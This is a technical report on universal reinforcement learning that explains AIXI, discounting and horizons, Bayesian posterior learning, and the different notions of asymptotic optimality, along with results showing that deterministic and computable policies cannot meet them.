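# Asymptotic optimality and its limits for universal reinforcement-learning agents

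## Agents, environments and the value of a policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn to act by trial and error. The agent starts out ignorant of its environment, tries actions, and receives a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can. Most of the theory assumes that the environment has a manageable number of states and that the agent can return to them repeatedly. General reinforcement learning, also known as universal artificial intelligence, drops these assumptions and mainly assumes that a computer program could simulate the environment. Its central question is whether an agent can still learn to act as well in the long run as one that knew the environment from the start, a property called asymptotic optimality.

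The best-known agent in this theory is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) covers it at book length. AIXI is a mathematical definition, not a program, but people who think about real systems still use it as a reference point. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places universal AI at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence. The theory mostly ignores how much computation an agent needs. With unlimited computing power, a machine could solve chess by working through the whole game tree, as Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, but in an unknown environment it would still have to learn how the environment works and decide how much reward to give up to do so.

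### The interaction cycle

At each time step t = 1, 2, 3, … the agent takes an action a_t and then receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands, the observations camera images, and the reward a signal from a human supervisor.

The history h_{<t} is the sequence of all actions and percepts before step t. A policy π maps each history to the next action or to a probability distribution over actions. An environment ν maps each history and action to a probability distribution over the next percept. The true environment μ is the one the agent is actually in. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history, which is the product, over all its steps, of the probability that π takes the action and the probability that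 ν returns the percept.

This definition of an environment is very broad, because the next percept may depend on everything that has happened so far. The standard theory uses Markov decision processes, in which the latest observation and the current action determine the probabilities of what comes next. A chess program can see nearly everything it needs to choose a move, but a shopper in a supermarket has to remember what is missing at home. Leike uses the shopping example to explain why a general agent needs memory. The broad definition also allows irreversible mistakes. An agent that loses a video game can start again and keep learning, but a robot that drives off a cliff cannot. Formal guarantees for Markov decision processes often assume ergodicity, which means roughly that the agent can always get back to any state. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically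 Optimal in General Environments*, remark that only the simplest applications satisfy this assumption.

Any environment is Markov if we treat the entire history as the state. This helps little, because the history grows by one action and one percept at every step, so no state ever occurs twice. The agent has to generalise from a single unbroken run of experience.

The framework still makes the strong assumption that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. For this reason, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, meaning that nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. The assumption is accurate for a program playing Go, but not for a machine that its surroundings could damage or reprogram.

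### Discounting, horizon and value

An agent that lives forever may collect an infinite amount of reward under many different policies, and a plain sum then cannot rank them. The usual remedy is a discount function, a sequence of non-negative weights γ_1, γ_2, … with a finite total, where γ_t is the weight of the reward at step t. The discount tail

Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} + …

is the weight that remains from step t on. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after the history h_{<t}, is the expected discounted future reward divided by this tail:

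V^π_ν(h_{<t}) = (1/Γ_t) · E[ γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + … | h_{<t} ].

With this division, all values lie between 0 and 1, and a policy that earns reward 1 at every step has value 1 at every step. Otherwise, every value would shrink towards zero along with the sum of the remaining weights, and comparing policies late in the agent's life would be meaningless. The optimal value V*_ν(h_{<t}) is the highest value that any policy can reach from that history. If the agent knew ν, it could calculate a policy that attains this value by looking ahead through the tree of possible futures, averaging over percepts and taking the maximum over actions.

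To calculate the value to within ε, it is enough to look ahead by the effective horizon H_t(ε), the smallest number of steps k for which Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t ≤ ε. Rewards beyond this horizon can change the value by at most ε.

Geometric discounting, the common choice, sets γ_t = γ^t for a fixed γ below 1. The ratio Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t is then γ^k for every t. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the horizon is the smallest k with 0.9^k ≤ 0.05. This is 29 steps, since 0.9^28 is about 0.052 and 0.9^29 about 0.047, and it stays the same throughout the agent's life. A fixed horizon is a limitation because, as Hutter (2006) observes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, there is always a task that needs a longer one; looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but far too short for chess.

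With the weights γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), by contrast, the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. Each weight equals 1/t − 1/(t+1), so the weights from step t on sum to Γ_t = 1/t. The ratio Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t is t/(t+k), which falls to 0.05 when k = 19t. The horizon is therefore 19 steps at step 1, 1,900 at step 100, and 190,000 at step 10,000. Hutter, who measures the horizon by the point where half the weight is left, gets exactly t steps and compares this with people, who at the age of k years seldom plan for more than the next k. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a further reason not to settle for geometric weights, because how fast the horizon grows affects which long-run guarantees are possible.

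In both schemes, a reward's weight depends on the step at which it arrives, not on its delay from the present. Hutter gives an example of what can go wrong when the weight depends on delay. Action a gives no reward. Action b gives a reward only the first time the agent takes it, and that reward is (k−1)/k at step k, so it rises slightly with every step of delay. An agent that always maximises its reward over the current step and the next will prefer to take a now and b afterwards. One step later it faces the same comparison and postpones b again, so it never receives any reward. With a fixed weight for each step, the plan that was best at step 1 is still best when the agent carries it out.

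### Every computable environment

An agent that does not know μ needs a set of candidate environments. The universal class contains every computable environment, meaning one whose percept probabilities a program can calculate. Lattimore and Hutter base this choice on the Church–Turing thesis, the unprovable but widely accepted claim that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute anything that is intuitively computable. Applied to physics, the thesis suggests that the universe is computable, perhaps with random noise added. Leike adds the physical argument that a system with finite volume and energy holds a finite amount of information and changes state only finitely often per unit of time.

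These arguments are plausible but well short of proof, though the practical case for the class doesn't depend on them entirely. Anyone who designs a learning agent for a narrower class assumes that it contains the true environment, and a theorem about that class gives no guarantee if the assumption is wrong. The universal class contains chess, driving, mowing a lawn, and any other task that someone could write as a simulation. The drawback is slower learning, and Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates of convergence are probably impossible to obtain for classes this large.

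The class is infinite but countable, since every program is a finite string and finite strings can be listed. A prior can therefore give each environment a weight w(ν) greater than zero. The universal prior makes this weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed universal computer. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) sees this rule as combining Ockham's preference for simple explanations with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence.

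No general procedure can separate the programs that always produce a next percept from those that at some point run forever without producing one, so the class of environments usually includes both. In this slightly larger class, an environment's probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. Program length also depends on the choice of universal computer. Switching computers changes every K(ν) by at most a fixed number of bits, so every environment keeps its positive weight, but that number can be large, and Leike warns that some universal computers are bad choices for AIXI.

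### The Bayes mixture and AIXI

The Bayes mixture ξ is the average of all environments in the class, weighted by the prior. For any sequence of actions, the probability that ξ gives to a sequence of percepts is

ξ(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t),

where the double bar marks the actions as given from outside. The mixture is itself an environment in the sense defined above, so policies have values in it.

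Experience shifts the weights by Bayes' rule. After the history h_{<t}, the posterior weight of an environment is

w(ν | h_{<t}) = w(ν) · ν(h_{<t}) / ξ(h_{<t}),

where ν(h_{<t}) is short for the probability of the percepts in the history given its actions. Environments that made the actual percepts likely gain weight at the expense of the others. A deterministic environment that gets one percept wrong drops to zero at once. Aslanides built a demonstration in which an agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward, and each candidate environment puts the dispenser on a different tile. In his main test maze the dispenser pays out with probability 0.75. If the candidates share that figure, a step onto a tile without a reward cuts the odds on that tile to a quarter, and the lost weight moves to the rest of the maze.

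A Bayes-optimal policy is one with the highest value in the mixture, and AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for the universal prior. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) defines AIXI by replacing μ with ξ in the equations for the best policy in a known environment μ. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the name AIXI more broadly, for the Bayes-optimal policy of any countable class. No program can compute AIXI. Leike shows that even a program that can revise its answer indefinitely cannot in general converge on AIXI's choices, though such programs exist for policies whose value is within any fixed ε of AIXI's.

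AIXI plans over futures in which its posterior has already been updated, so it includes the value of information when it evaluates an action. It has no separate exploration module. Suppose there are two buttons and γ = 0.9. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second always gives 1 in one candidate environment, which has weight 0.2, and always gives 0 in the other, which has weight 0.8. Pressing the second button once has an expected reward of only 0.2, but the agent then knows which environment it is in and can receive either 1 or 0.5 on every later step. The value of trying the second button is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.56, compared with 0.5 for staying with the first, so the Bayes-optimal policy tries the second button.

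### What the posterior is sure to learn

Two facts hold for every policy if the true environment μ belongs to the class and has positive prior weight.

The first is that, with probability 1, the posterior weight of μ does not fall to zero. By Bayes' rule that weight equals w(μ) divided by the ratio ξ(h_{<t})/μ(h_{<t}), so it could vanish only if the ratio grew without bound. The ratio behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on each percept at odds that are fair under μ, staking money according to the predictions of ξ. No betting scheme makes money on average at fair odds, so the fortune is a martingale (or, if ξ sometimes loses probability to silent programs, a supermartingale, whose expected value can fall but not rise). A non-negative process of either kind converges to a finite limit with probability 1. The same reasoning shows that the chance of μ ever dropping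 to a hundredth of its initial weight is at most one in a hundred.

A Bayesian agent comes to predict correctly the results of the actions it actually takes. Its mixture ξ contains the true environment μ with weight w(μ), so ξ assigns every history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ assigns it. Surprise, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of what happened. The total surprise under ξ over any history therefore exceeds that under μ by at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits. If w(μ) is 2^(−1000), the excess is at most 1000 bits over the agent's whole infinite life. Prediction errors of a fixed size that kept recurring would eventually push the excess past this bound.

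This covers the next percept. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 extends the conclusion to the entire future: under the policy π that the agent follows, the largest gap between the probabilities that ξ and μ give to any future event goes to zero with probability 1. Value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so it can differ between the two environments by no more than this gap. Leike concludes that

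V^π_ξ(h_{<t}) − V^π_μ(h_{<t}) → 0 with probability 1.

In the long run, then, the agent estimates correctly how well its own policy will do.

The theorem does not cover policies the agent does not follow. In the example with two buttons, suppose the generous environment is the true one but starts with a weight of 0.05. The value of trying the second button falls to about 0.48, less than the safe 0.5 from the first, so the agent keeps pressing the first. It predicts every reward it receives perfectly. The weight of the true environment stays at 0.05 because both candidates agree on everything the agent sees, and the agent keeps earning half of what it could. AIXI can fail to explore in the same way.

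## What it means to be optimal in the long run

An agent that starts out ignorant can't be expected to act optimally from the first step, since it has to spend some time exploring. A more reasonable demand is that its losses fade as it learns. Accurate predictions of its own future reward are not enough for this, because the agent that kept pressing the safe button also predicted its rewards perfectly. The comparison has to be with the best that any policy could do in the true environment. Let

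Δ_t = V*_μ(h_{<t}) − V^π_μ(h_{<t})

be the gap of a policy π at step t. The gap lies between 0 and 1. It is zero exactly when no other way of continuing from h_{<t} has a higher value.

### What the gap measures

Both terms use the history that π has produced by acting in μ. The gap therefore measures how much more the optimal policy would gain than π if it took over from the agent's current situation, not from step 1. Losses that the agent can no longer do anything about don't count. An agent that wastes its first thousand steps and acts optimally afterwards has a gap of zero from step 1,001 on, however much reward it lost in those steps. An agent stuck in a trap also counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

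If a definition uses only the limit of the gap, no finite stretch at the beginning affects whether an agent meets it. In *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (2017), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues remark that an optimal agent in this sense can be arbitrarily lazy. They see a tension between such definitions and discounting, which gives the present more weight than the future. With γ = 0.9, the first 29 steps carry more than 95 per cent of the weight in the value at step 1, but asymptotic optimality places no condition on them.

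Dividing by Γ_t makes the limit of the gap meaningful. Without the division, the gap would shrink to zero along with the remaining weights, so every policy would be asymptotically optimal in every environment, even a policy that never receives any reward when it could receive 1 at every step.

The gap also includes future mistakes. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 acts well now but will miss a reward of 1 five steps later. Its gap is already 0.1 × 0.9^5, or about 0.06. If the policy is stochastic, its value averages over future choices, so an unlikely mistake adds little to the gap.

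### Three kinds of convergence

The history is random, so the gap is too, and a sequence of random quantities can go to zero in several ways. In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter introduced the strictest requirement and a much looser one for deterministic environments, and both can also be applied to random environments.

A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every μ in the class,

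Δ_t → 0 with probability 1.

On almost every run, there is a step after which the gap stays below 0.1, a later step after which it stays below 0.01, and so on for any tolerance.

A policy is asymptotically optimal in mean if, for every μ in the class,

E[Δ_t] → 0,

where the expectation is over the histories that π produces in μ. If we run the agent many times and look at all the runs at the same late step, the average gap across runs is small. A few runs may still be going badly at that step, and different runs may go badly at different steps.

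Asymptotic optimality in mean is equivalent to asymptotic optimality in probability, which requires that the probability of a gap larger than ε goes to zero for every ε > 0. Because the gap Δ_t is between 0 and 1, P(Δ_t > ε) ≤ E[Δ_t]/ε and E[Δ_t] ≤ ε + P(Δ_t > ε), so each condition implies the other. Leike and colleagues compare this notion with "probably approximately correct" guarantees, under which the gap is also small with high probability. Those guarantees normally include a bound on the number of steps needed, polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of failure, while asymptotic optimality in mean gives no rate of convergence.

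A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if, for every μ in the class,

(Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_n)/n → 0 with probability 1.

Here the average is over the steps of a single life. The agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them goes to zero. Lattimore and Hutter admit that this definition looks somewhat arbitrary. They could have allowed fewer serious errors, say fewer than log n in the first n steps, but chose the weakest requirement of this form that still made sense to them. They think an agent must be allowed some serious errors if it is to learn the true environment.

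They say that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, while a weakly optimal one may explore forever, but ever more rarely. This is only roughly true, because in some cases a strongly optimal agent can keep trying inferior actions forever if it does so rarely enough. In a two-armed bandit, for example, the agent chooses between two arms at every step. Suppose the bad arm always gives reward 0 and the good arm always gives reward 1, and the agent pulls the bad arm at step t with probability 1/t, independently of its earlier choices. The gap at step t is a weighted average of 1/t, 1/(t+1) and so on, so it is at most 1/t and goes to zero, which makes the agent strongly asymptotically optimal in this bandit. But the probabilities 1/t add up to infinity and the choices are independent, so the agent pulls the bad arm infinitely often with probability 1.

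### Which notion implies which

Strong asymptotic optimality implies the other two. If the gap goes to zero on a run, so does its average over time, which gives weak optimality. Optimality in mean follows because, for any ε > 0, E[Δ_t] is at most ε plus the probability that the gap exceeds ε at step t, and that probability goes to zero.

Weak optimality does not imply optimality in mean. One counterexample is an agent that Leike describes to make a point about regret. It plays the same bandit under geometric discounting and pulls the bad arm exactly at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. This discounting always gives the current step a fraction 1 − γ of the remaining weight, so the agent has a gap of at least 1 − γ (0.1 for γ = 0.9) at each of those steps. Nothing in this example is random, so the expected gap equals the actual gap and does not converge to zero.

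The average gap does. A bad pull adds 1 − γ to the gap at the step where it happens, (1 − γ)γ to the gap one step earlier, (1 − γ)γ² to the gap before that, and so on back to step 1. These contributions add up to less than 1, however early or late the pull comes. In its first million steps the agent pulls the bad arm 20 times, so its average gap is then at most about 20/1,000,000, or 0.00002. (The reward it has lost by then is 20, and this total grows only logarithmically with time.)

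Whether this agent is optimal depends on the discount function, because an occasional one-step lapse matters only if the agent's horizon stays short. With the weights γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), the current step carries only 1/(t+1) of the remaining weight. The gap at step t is then at most 4/(3t), which tends to zero, so the same agent is strongly asymptotically optimal.

The opposite direction requires randomness, because in a deterministic environment a deterministic policy that is optimal in mean is also strongly optimal. Suppose an agent in the same bandit chooses an arm independently at each of steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. At step 2^n it chooses the bad arm with probability 1/n and the good arm otherwise, then repeats that choice until step 2^(n+1). Throughout this block, the agent is on the bad arm with probability 1/n, and the probability is lower in later blocks, so the expected gap is at most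 1/n. The gap falls slowly, to about 0.05 after a million steps, but it goes to zero, so the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean.

This agent is not weakly optimal. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite and the choices are independent, so with probability 1 the agent spends infinitely many whole blocks on the bad arm. During a bad block the gap is close to 1, except at the very start and over the last few steps. Each block is as long as everything before it, so when a bad block ends, the gap has been close to 1 for about half of the agent's life so far. The average gap therefore returns to at least about one half infinitely often.

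According to Leike, optimality in mean permits bad mistakes as long as their probability goes to zero, while weak optimality permits them as long as the fraction of time spent on them goes to zero. Neither guarantee implies the other, although either one makes the expected time-average go to zero. The two examples also show that neither implies strong optimality.

Strong asymptotic optimality, asymptotic optimality in mean and weak asymptotic optimality are all attainable for suitable environment classes and discount functions. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) lists an agent for each. Inq, which randomises its exploration, is strongly optimal. Thompson sampling, which acts on environments drawn at random from its posterior, is optimal in mean. BayesExp, which adds phases of exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent, is weakly optimal.

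### The self-optimising property

Nine years before these definitions appeared, Hutter studied a property that is easy to confuse with them in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002). He calls a policy self-optimising if its value converges to the optimal value in every environment of the class. This property differs from the later definitions in the history from which the value is measured. Hutter allows any past actions, so the policy's value must converge to the optimal value on every history, including those that another policy produced. The qualification "with probability 1" applies only to the percepts.

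The two buttons from the previous section show that a strongly asymptotically optimal policy need not be self-optimising. The first button always pays 0.5. The second always pays 1 in the generous environment and always pays 0 in the other. Consider a policy that presses the second button at step 1 and afterwards presses it only if it has paid 1 before. On its own histories, this policy has a gap of zero from step 2 on, so it is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of these two environments. If it instead takes over after someone else has pressed the first button a hundred times, the second button has never paid 1, so the policy never presses it. Its gap in the generous environment is then 0.5 forever, so it is not self-optimising.

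Hutter's theorem gives a condition under which the Bayes-optimal policy for any countable class of environments is self-optimising in that class. The condition is that there are comparison policies π_1, π_2, … such that, on every history and for every environment ν in the class, the difference between V*_ν and the value of π_t at step t goes to zero. This condition is also necessary, since the Bayes-optimal policy can serve as its own comparison. So if any policy is self-optimising, the Bayes-optimal one is too, and the designer need not know how the other policy works. The comparison policies can differ at every step and need not form a consistent plan.

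The proof is short. Write B for the Bayes-optimal policy and leave out the history h_{<t} in the values. Then

w(μ | h_{<t}) · (V*_μ − V^B_μ)
≤ Σ_ν w(ν | h_{<t}) · (V*_ν − V^B_ν)
≤ Σ_ν w(ν | h_{<t}) · (V*_ν − V^{π_t}_ν).

The first inequality holds because the left side is one term of the sum and no term is negative. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal policy B has the highest posterior-weighted average value of all policies, so replacing it with π_t cannot reduce the average gap. By assumption every gap in the last line goes to zero, and since the gaps are bounded, their weighted sum does too. With probability 1, w(μ | h_{<t}) stays bounded away from zero, so we can divide by it and conclude that B's gap in the true environment μ also goes to zero. If μ has posterior weight 0.01 and π_t has an average gap of 0.0001, B's gap in μ is at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01.

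Leike calls the theorem a source of great confusion because Hutter's later book doesn't make very clear which histories the theorem refers to. The theorem does not imply that the Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in the class whenever some policy is. A policy that explores well may close the gap on the histories it produces itself. The theorem then guarantees only that a Bayes-optimal agent would do well if it took over after such a history, when the other policy has already done the exploring. The theorem applies to a Bayes-optimal agent acting alone only if the comparison policies close the gap on the histories that this agent produces. Those histories are hard to characterise, so in practice one has to prove the condition for all histories.

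The agent also cannot explore first and then switch to the Bayes-optimal policy once it has learned enough. Leike rejects this plan because the right time to switch depends on the gap in the true environment, which the agent does not know.

### Why a growing horizon helps in ergodic environments

The two-button example also shows when the condition holds. With geometric weights at γ = 0.9 and a prior weight of 0.05 on the generous environment, the Bayes-optimal agent never tries the second button. Suppose the weights are instead γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)). A comparison policy that presses the second button once and then keeps to the better one loses at most 0.5, and only at one step. That step carries 1/(t+1) of the remaining weight, so the loss vanishes as t grows, for any history, and the theorem applies.

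The Bayes-optimal agent must therefore try the second button at some point, and we can calculate when. Suppose it does so at step s. In the generous environment it gains 0.5 at every step from s on, and the total weight of those steps is 1/s. In the other environment it loses 0.5 at step s alone, which has weight 1/(s(s+1)). Compared with never trying, the expected gain is

0.5 × [0.05/s − 0.95/(s(s+1))].

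This is negative before step 18, zero at step 18, and reaches its maximum at both steps 36 and 37. The agent presses the safe button until then and tries the other one once. By that point, the reward it gives up by testing has become small relative to the future reward that the test might improve, although its beliefs have not changed.

Hutter extends this reasoning to finite-state Markov decision processes that are ergodic in the mild sense that at least one policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. The comparison policy π_t ignores everything that happened before step t. It acts at random for a while, estimates the transition probabilities from the results, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. Ergodicity ensures that random actions reach every state from wherever the agent is. The guaranteed chance of reaching a given state can be tiny. With 10 states,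 4 actions and no possible transition less likely than 0.1, Hutter's bound for doing so within nine steps is (0.1/4)^9, or about 4 in 10^15. But the chance is positive and does not depend on t, so for any desired accuracy a fixed number of exploratory steps is enough, however late the policy begins.

How much an agent loses by exploring depends on the horizon. If exploration takes 10,000 steps and the weights are 1/(t(t+1)), an agent that begins at step 1,000,000 loses about 1 per cent of the remaining weight, and one that begins later loses less. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, an agent that explores for 10,000 steps loses practically all the remaining weight, however late it begins. Hutter requires that γ_{t+1}/γ_t go to 1, a condition that geometric discounting violates. Under this condition, the Bayes-optimal policy for any countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes,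 such as all those with rational transition probabilities, is self-optimising and therefore also strongly asymptotically optimal.

Hutter also gives a rate for agents that maximise their undiscounted average reward over a lifespan of m steps, fixed in advance. Exploring for the first m^(2/3) steps takes up a fraction m^(−1/3) of the lifespan, and the remaining estimation errors reduce the average reward by about the same amount. For a finite class, the Bayes-optimal policy's average loss is at most a constant times m^(−1/3). With a lifespan of a million steps, this means exploring for 10,000 steps and an average loss of the order of 1 per cent, if the constants are moderate.

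### Why the theorem does not reach the universal class

In the class of all computable environments, no policy is self-optimising. For example, an agent may be in a corridor with two doors, where waiting gives no reward and changes nothing. In one computable environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step from then on and the right door to a reward of 0 forever. In another, the doors are swapped. While the agent only waits, it cannot tell the two environments apart. If its policy then goes through the left door with probability p and the right door with probability q, its value is at most p in the first environment and at most q in the second, while the optimal value is 1 in both. Since p + q is at most 1, the two gaps from the optimal value add up to at least 1, however long the agent has waited and however it discounts, so they cannot both go to zero.

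As the horizon grew, testing the second button gave up a smaller share of the available reward because the agent could go back to the first, which it cannot do here. The method would fail even without irreversible choices, because the universal class also contains environments in which a worthwhile test takes an entire effective horizon, however long that horizon becomes.

None of this proves that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for success on every history, but AIXI only has to succeed on its own history. This is much easier in the corridor. A policy that walks through the left door at step 1 has a gap of zero from step 2 on in both environments, so it meets all three definitions of asymptotic optimality, even though it will never receive any reward in one of the environments.

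## Why deterministic, computable and very far-sighted agents fall short

No policy is self-optimising in the universal class. Asymptotic optimality is weaker, because it concerns only the histories that the agent itself produces, so some policy might still achieve it. In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter proved three negative results about deterministic policies. If the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. No computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. With the weights γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), under which the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal.

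All three results hold even if every environment in the class is deterministic. They also hold for the universal class, since an agent that fails in one environment still fails after we add others to the class.

The proofs about strong optimality and about far-sighted agents follow the same pattern. They start with a simple environment μ and assume that the agent is optimal in it. Exploring μ only loses reward, so an optimal agent can explore only a limited amount. The proofs then construct an environment ν that gives this agent the same percepts as μ but contains a better option that only longer exploration would reveal. A deterministic agent takes the same actions when it receives the same percepts, so it never finds the better option in ν.

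### A reward behind three steps

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 has two actions, "up" and "down", and observes nothing except its reward. In the environment μ, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. The optimal policy always goes up and has a value of 0.5. If the agent is about to go down three times in a row, its value is at most 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.3645, which is at least 0.1355 below the optimum. For a strongly optimal agent this gap must tend to 0, so there is a step T from which it never again goes down three times in a row.

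The environment ν is identical to μ before step T. From then on, "up" still gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" still gives 0, until the agent has gone down three times in a row. The third "down" and every "down" after it give a reward of 1. Our agent never goes down three times in a row after T, so it receives the same rewards as in μ and its value is at most 0.5. If it went down at every step from now on, it would receive 0 for at most two steps and 1 at every step after that, for a value of at least 0.9² = 0.81. The gap is therefore at least 0.31 at every step from T on, so our agent, which is strongly optimal in μ, is not even weakly optimal in ν.

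The argument also works for incomputable policies, because ν doesn't simulate the agent. A program for ν only has to contain the number T and the rule about runs. T may not be computable from a description of the policy, but it is a finite number, so some program contains it. The result therefore covers AIXI, provided that AIXI breaks ties between equally good actions by a fixed rule.

With γ = 0.9, any run length from one to seven works, since a reward that starts with the seventh "down" is still worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Short runs are not enough for an agent whose horizon grows, because a single "down" late in its life loses almost none of the remaining value. The agent could therefore keep trying "down" forever while its gap in μ went to zero. Lattimore and Hutter instead let the run length depend on the horizon, making the run just long enough to use up a quarter of the remaining weight.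 Such a run lowers the value in μ to at most 3/8, while a lasting reward of 1 that starts with its last step is worth at least 3/4.

In this report's notation, the length of this run is H_t(3/4). The 2011 paper uses H_t(1/4), because its horizon is defined by the share of the weight that the coming steps cover, while ours is defined by the share left over. It also doesn't count step t. Apart from exact ties, its H_t(p) equals our H_t(1 − p) − 1. For γ = 0.9, the paper's value is 2 and ours is 3, and both describe a run at steps t, t+1 and t+2.

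The discount function has to be computable because the program for ν must calculate how long the run should be. Lattimore and Hutter think strongly optimal policies probably exist for some incomputable discount functions, but expect those functions to be pathological.

### The restriction to deterministic policies

The 2011 paper proves that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in the universal class. The abstract's wording is broader ("no agent can satisfy the strong version"), but the paper defines a policy as a function from histories to actions, which excludes stochastic agents. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), from the same group, credit the earlier paper with ruling out deterministic policies and then construct a stochastic agent that is strongly optimal if its horizon is bounded. Leike also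 stresses the restriction to deterministic policies and applies it to the result about far-sighted agents.

Randomness matters because a stochastic agent can keep exploring while its gap goes to zero, like the agent that pulled the bandit's bad arm with probability 1/t. That rate is too low for the environment ν above, where the agent has to go down three times in a row. The agent does this starting at step t with probability about 1/t³. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 it happens only finitely many times.

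Suppose the agent goes down with probability t^(−1/3) at each step t, independently of its earlier choices, until a "down" pays 1, and from then on always goes down. This is enough to make it strongly optimal in μ and in every ν of this kind. Its gap in μ is at most 0.5 × t^(−1/3), which is 0.005 at step 1,000,000 and goes to zero. In ν, the probability of three "downs" in a row starting at step t is about 1/t until the agent finds the reward, and these probabilities sum to infinity. With probability 1 the agent therefore makes such a run after step T, however late T is, and finds the reward.

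The agent has to make a fresh random choice at every step. If it decided at random when to start a run but then always finished the run, two more "down" actions would be certain after the first. The gap at that moment would be at least 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.09) = 0.095, and this would happen infinitely often.

Strong optimality and optimality in mean coincide when the policy and the environment are both deterministic, so no deterministic policy is asymptotically optimal in mean in the universal class either. An agent must randomise to meet either standard in that class.

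### Computable policies

The result about computable policies has a much shorter proof, which uses only one environment. Let π be a computable deterministic policy. At every step, the environment runs the program for π on the history so far to compute π's next action. It gives reward 0 for that action and 1 for any other. Because π is computable, so is the environment. The optimal value is 1 after every history, while π always has value 0. This gap of 1 at every step means that π fails by all three definitions, whatever the discount function. Lattimore and Hutter take the idea from Shane Legg's work on prediction.

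Learning from its failures doesn't help π. Suppose π contains a rule that makes it do the opposite of its usual action after a hundred rewards of zero. The environment runs π's program, including this rule, so it gives a reward of 0 for the opposite action as soon as π switches to it.

Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, though they thought it unlikely. A small change to the environment rules this out too. The environment now calculates the probability that π goes up, to within 0.01, and gives a reward of 1 for "up" if the result is at most 0.5 and for "down" otherwise. The other action gets 0. The environment has to approximate because no program can always decide whether a computable number is exactly 0.5. π chooses the rewarded action with probability at most 0.51 after any history, so its value is at most 0.51. The optimal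 value is still 1, so the gap is always at least 0.49.

This covers every program that flips coins and finishes choosing its action with probability 1. Another program can estimate its action probabilities to any desired accuracy by running it on the possible sequences of coin flips until the unfinished runs have negligible total probability. Randomness therefore removes the obstacle to strong optimality only for agents that no program can implement.

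How much this matters in practice depends on the environments an agent is likely to meet. Each computable policy fails in an environment built around it, and that environment is about as complex as the policy. Lattimore and Hutter see this as a problem if the world is adversarial, which in general it doesn't appear to be. They add that an environment containing another learning agent could lead to an unbounded arms race in complexity.

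The difficulty also comes from the size of the class of computable environments. No program can list all the computable environments and nothing else, because it cannot exclude every program that at some point stops producing output. For a smaller class of computable environments that a program can list, the weakly optimal agent that Lattimore and Hutter construct for geometric discounting can run on a computer with a source of random numbers. The finite-state Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards form one such class.

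Leike shows that a weakly optimal policy for the full class can be close to computable. If the horizon grows slowly enough compared with the agent's age, a program can approximate such a policy by repeatedly revising its answer, which eventually settles. This holds even for random environments. But nobody can tell in general when the program has made its last revision, so an agent that has to act at a fixed time may act on a wrong answer.

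### Horizons that grow with age

With the weights γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), the t steps starting at step t carry half of the remaining weight. To find out whether a long investment pays off, the agent may therefore have to explore for as long as it has already been running. Lattimore and Hutter show that this prevents any deterministic policy from being even weakly asymptotically optimal.

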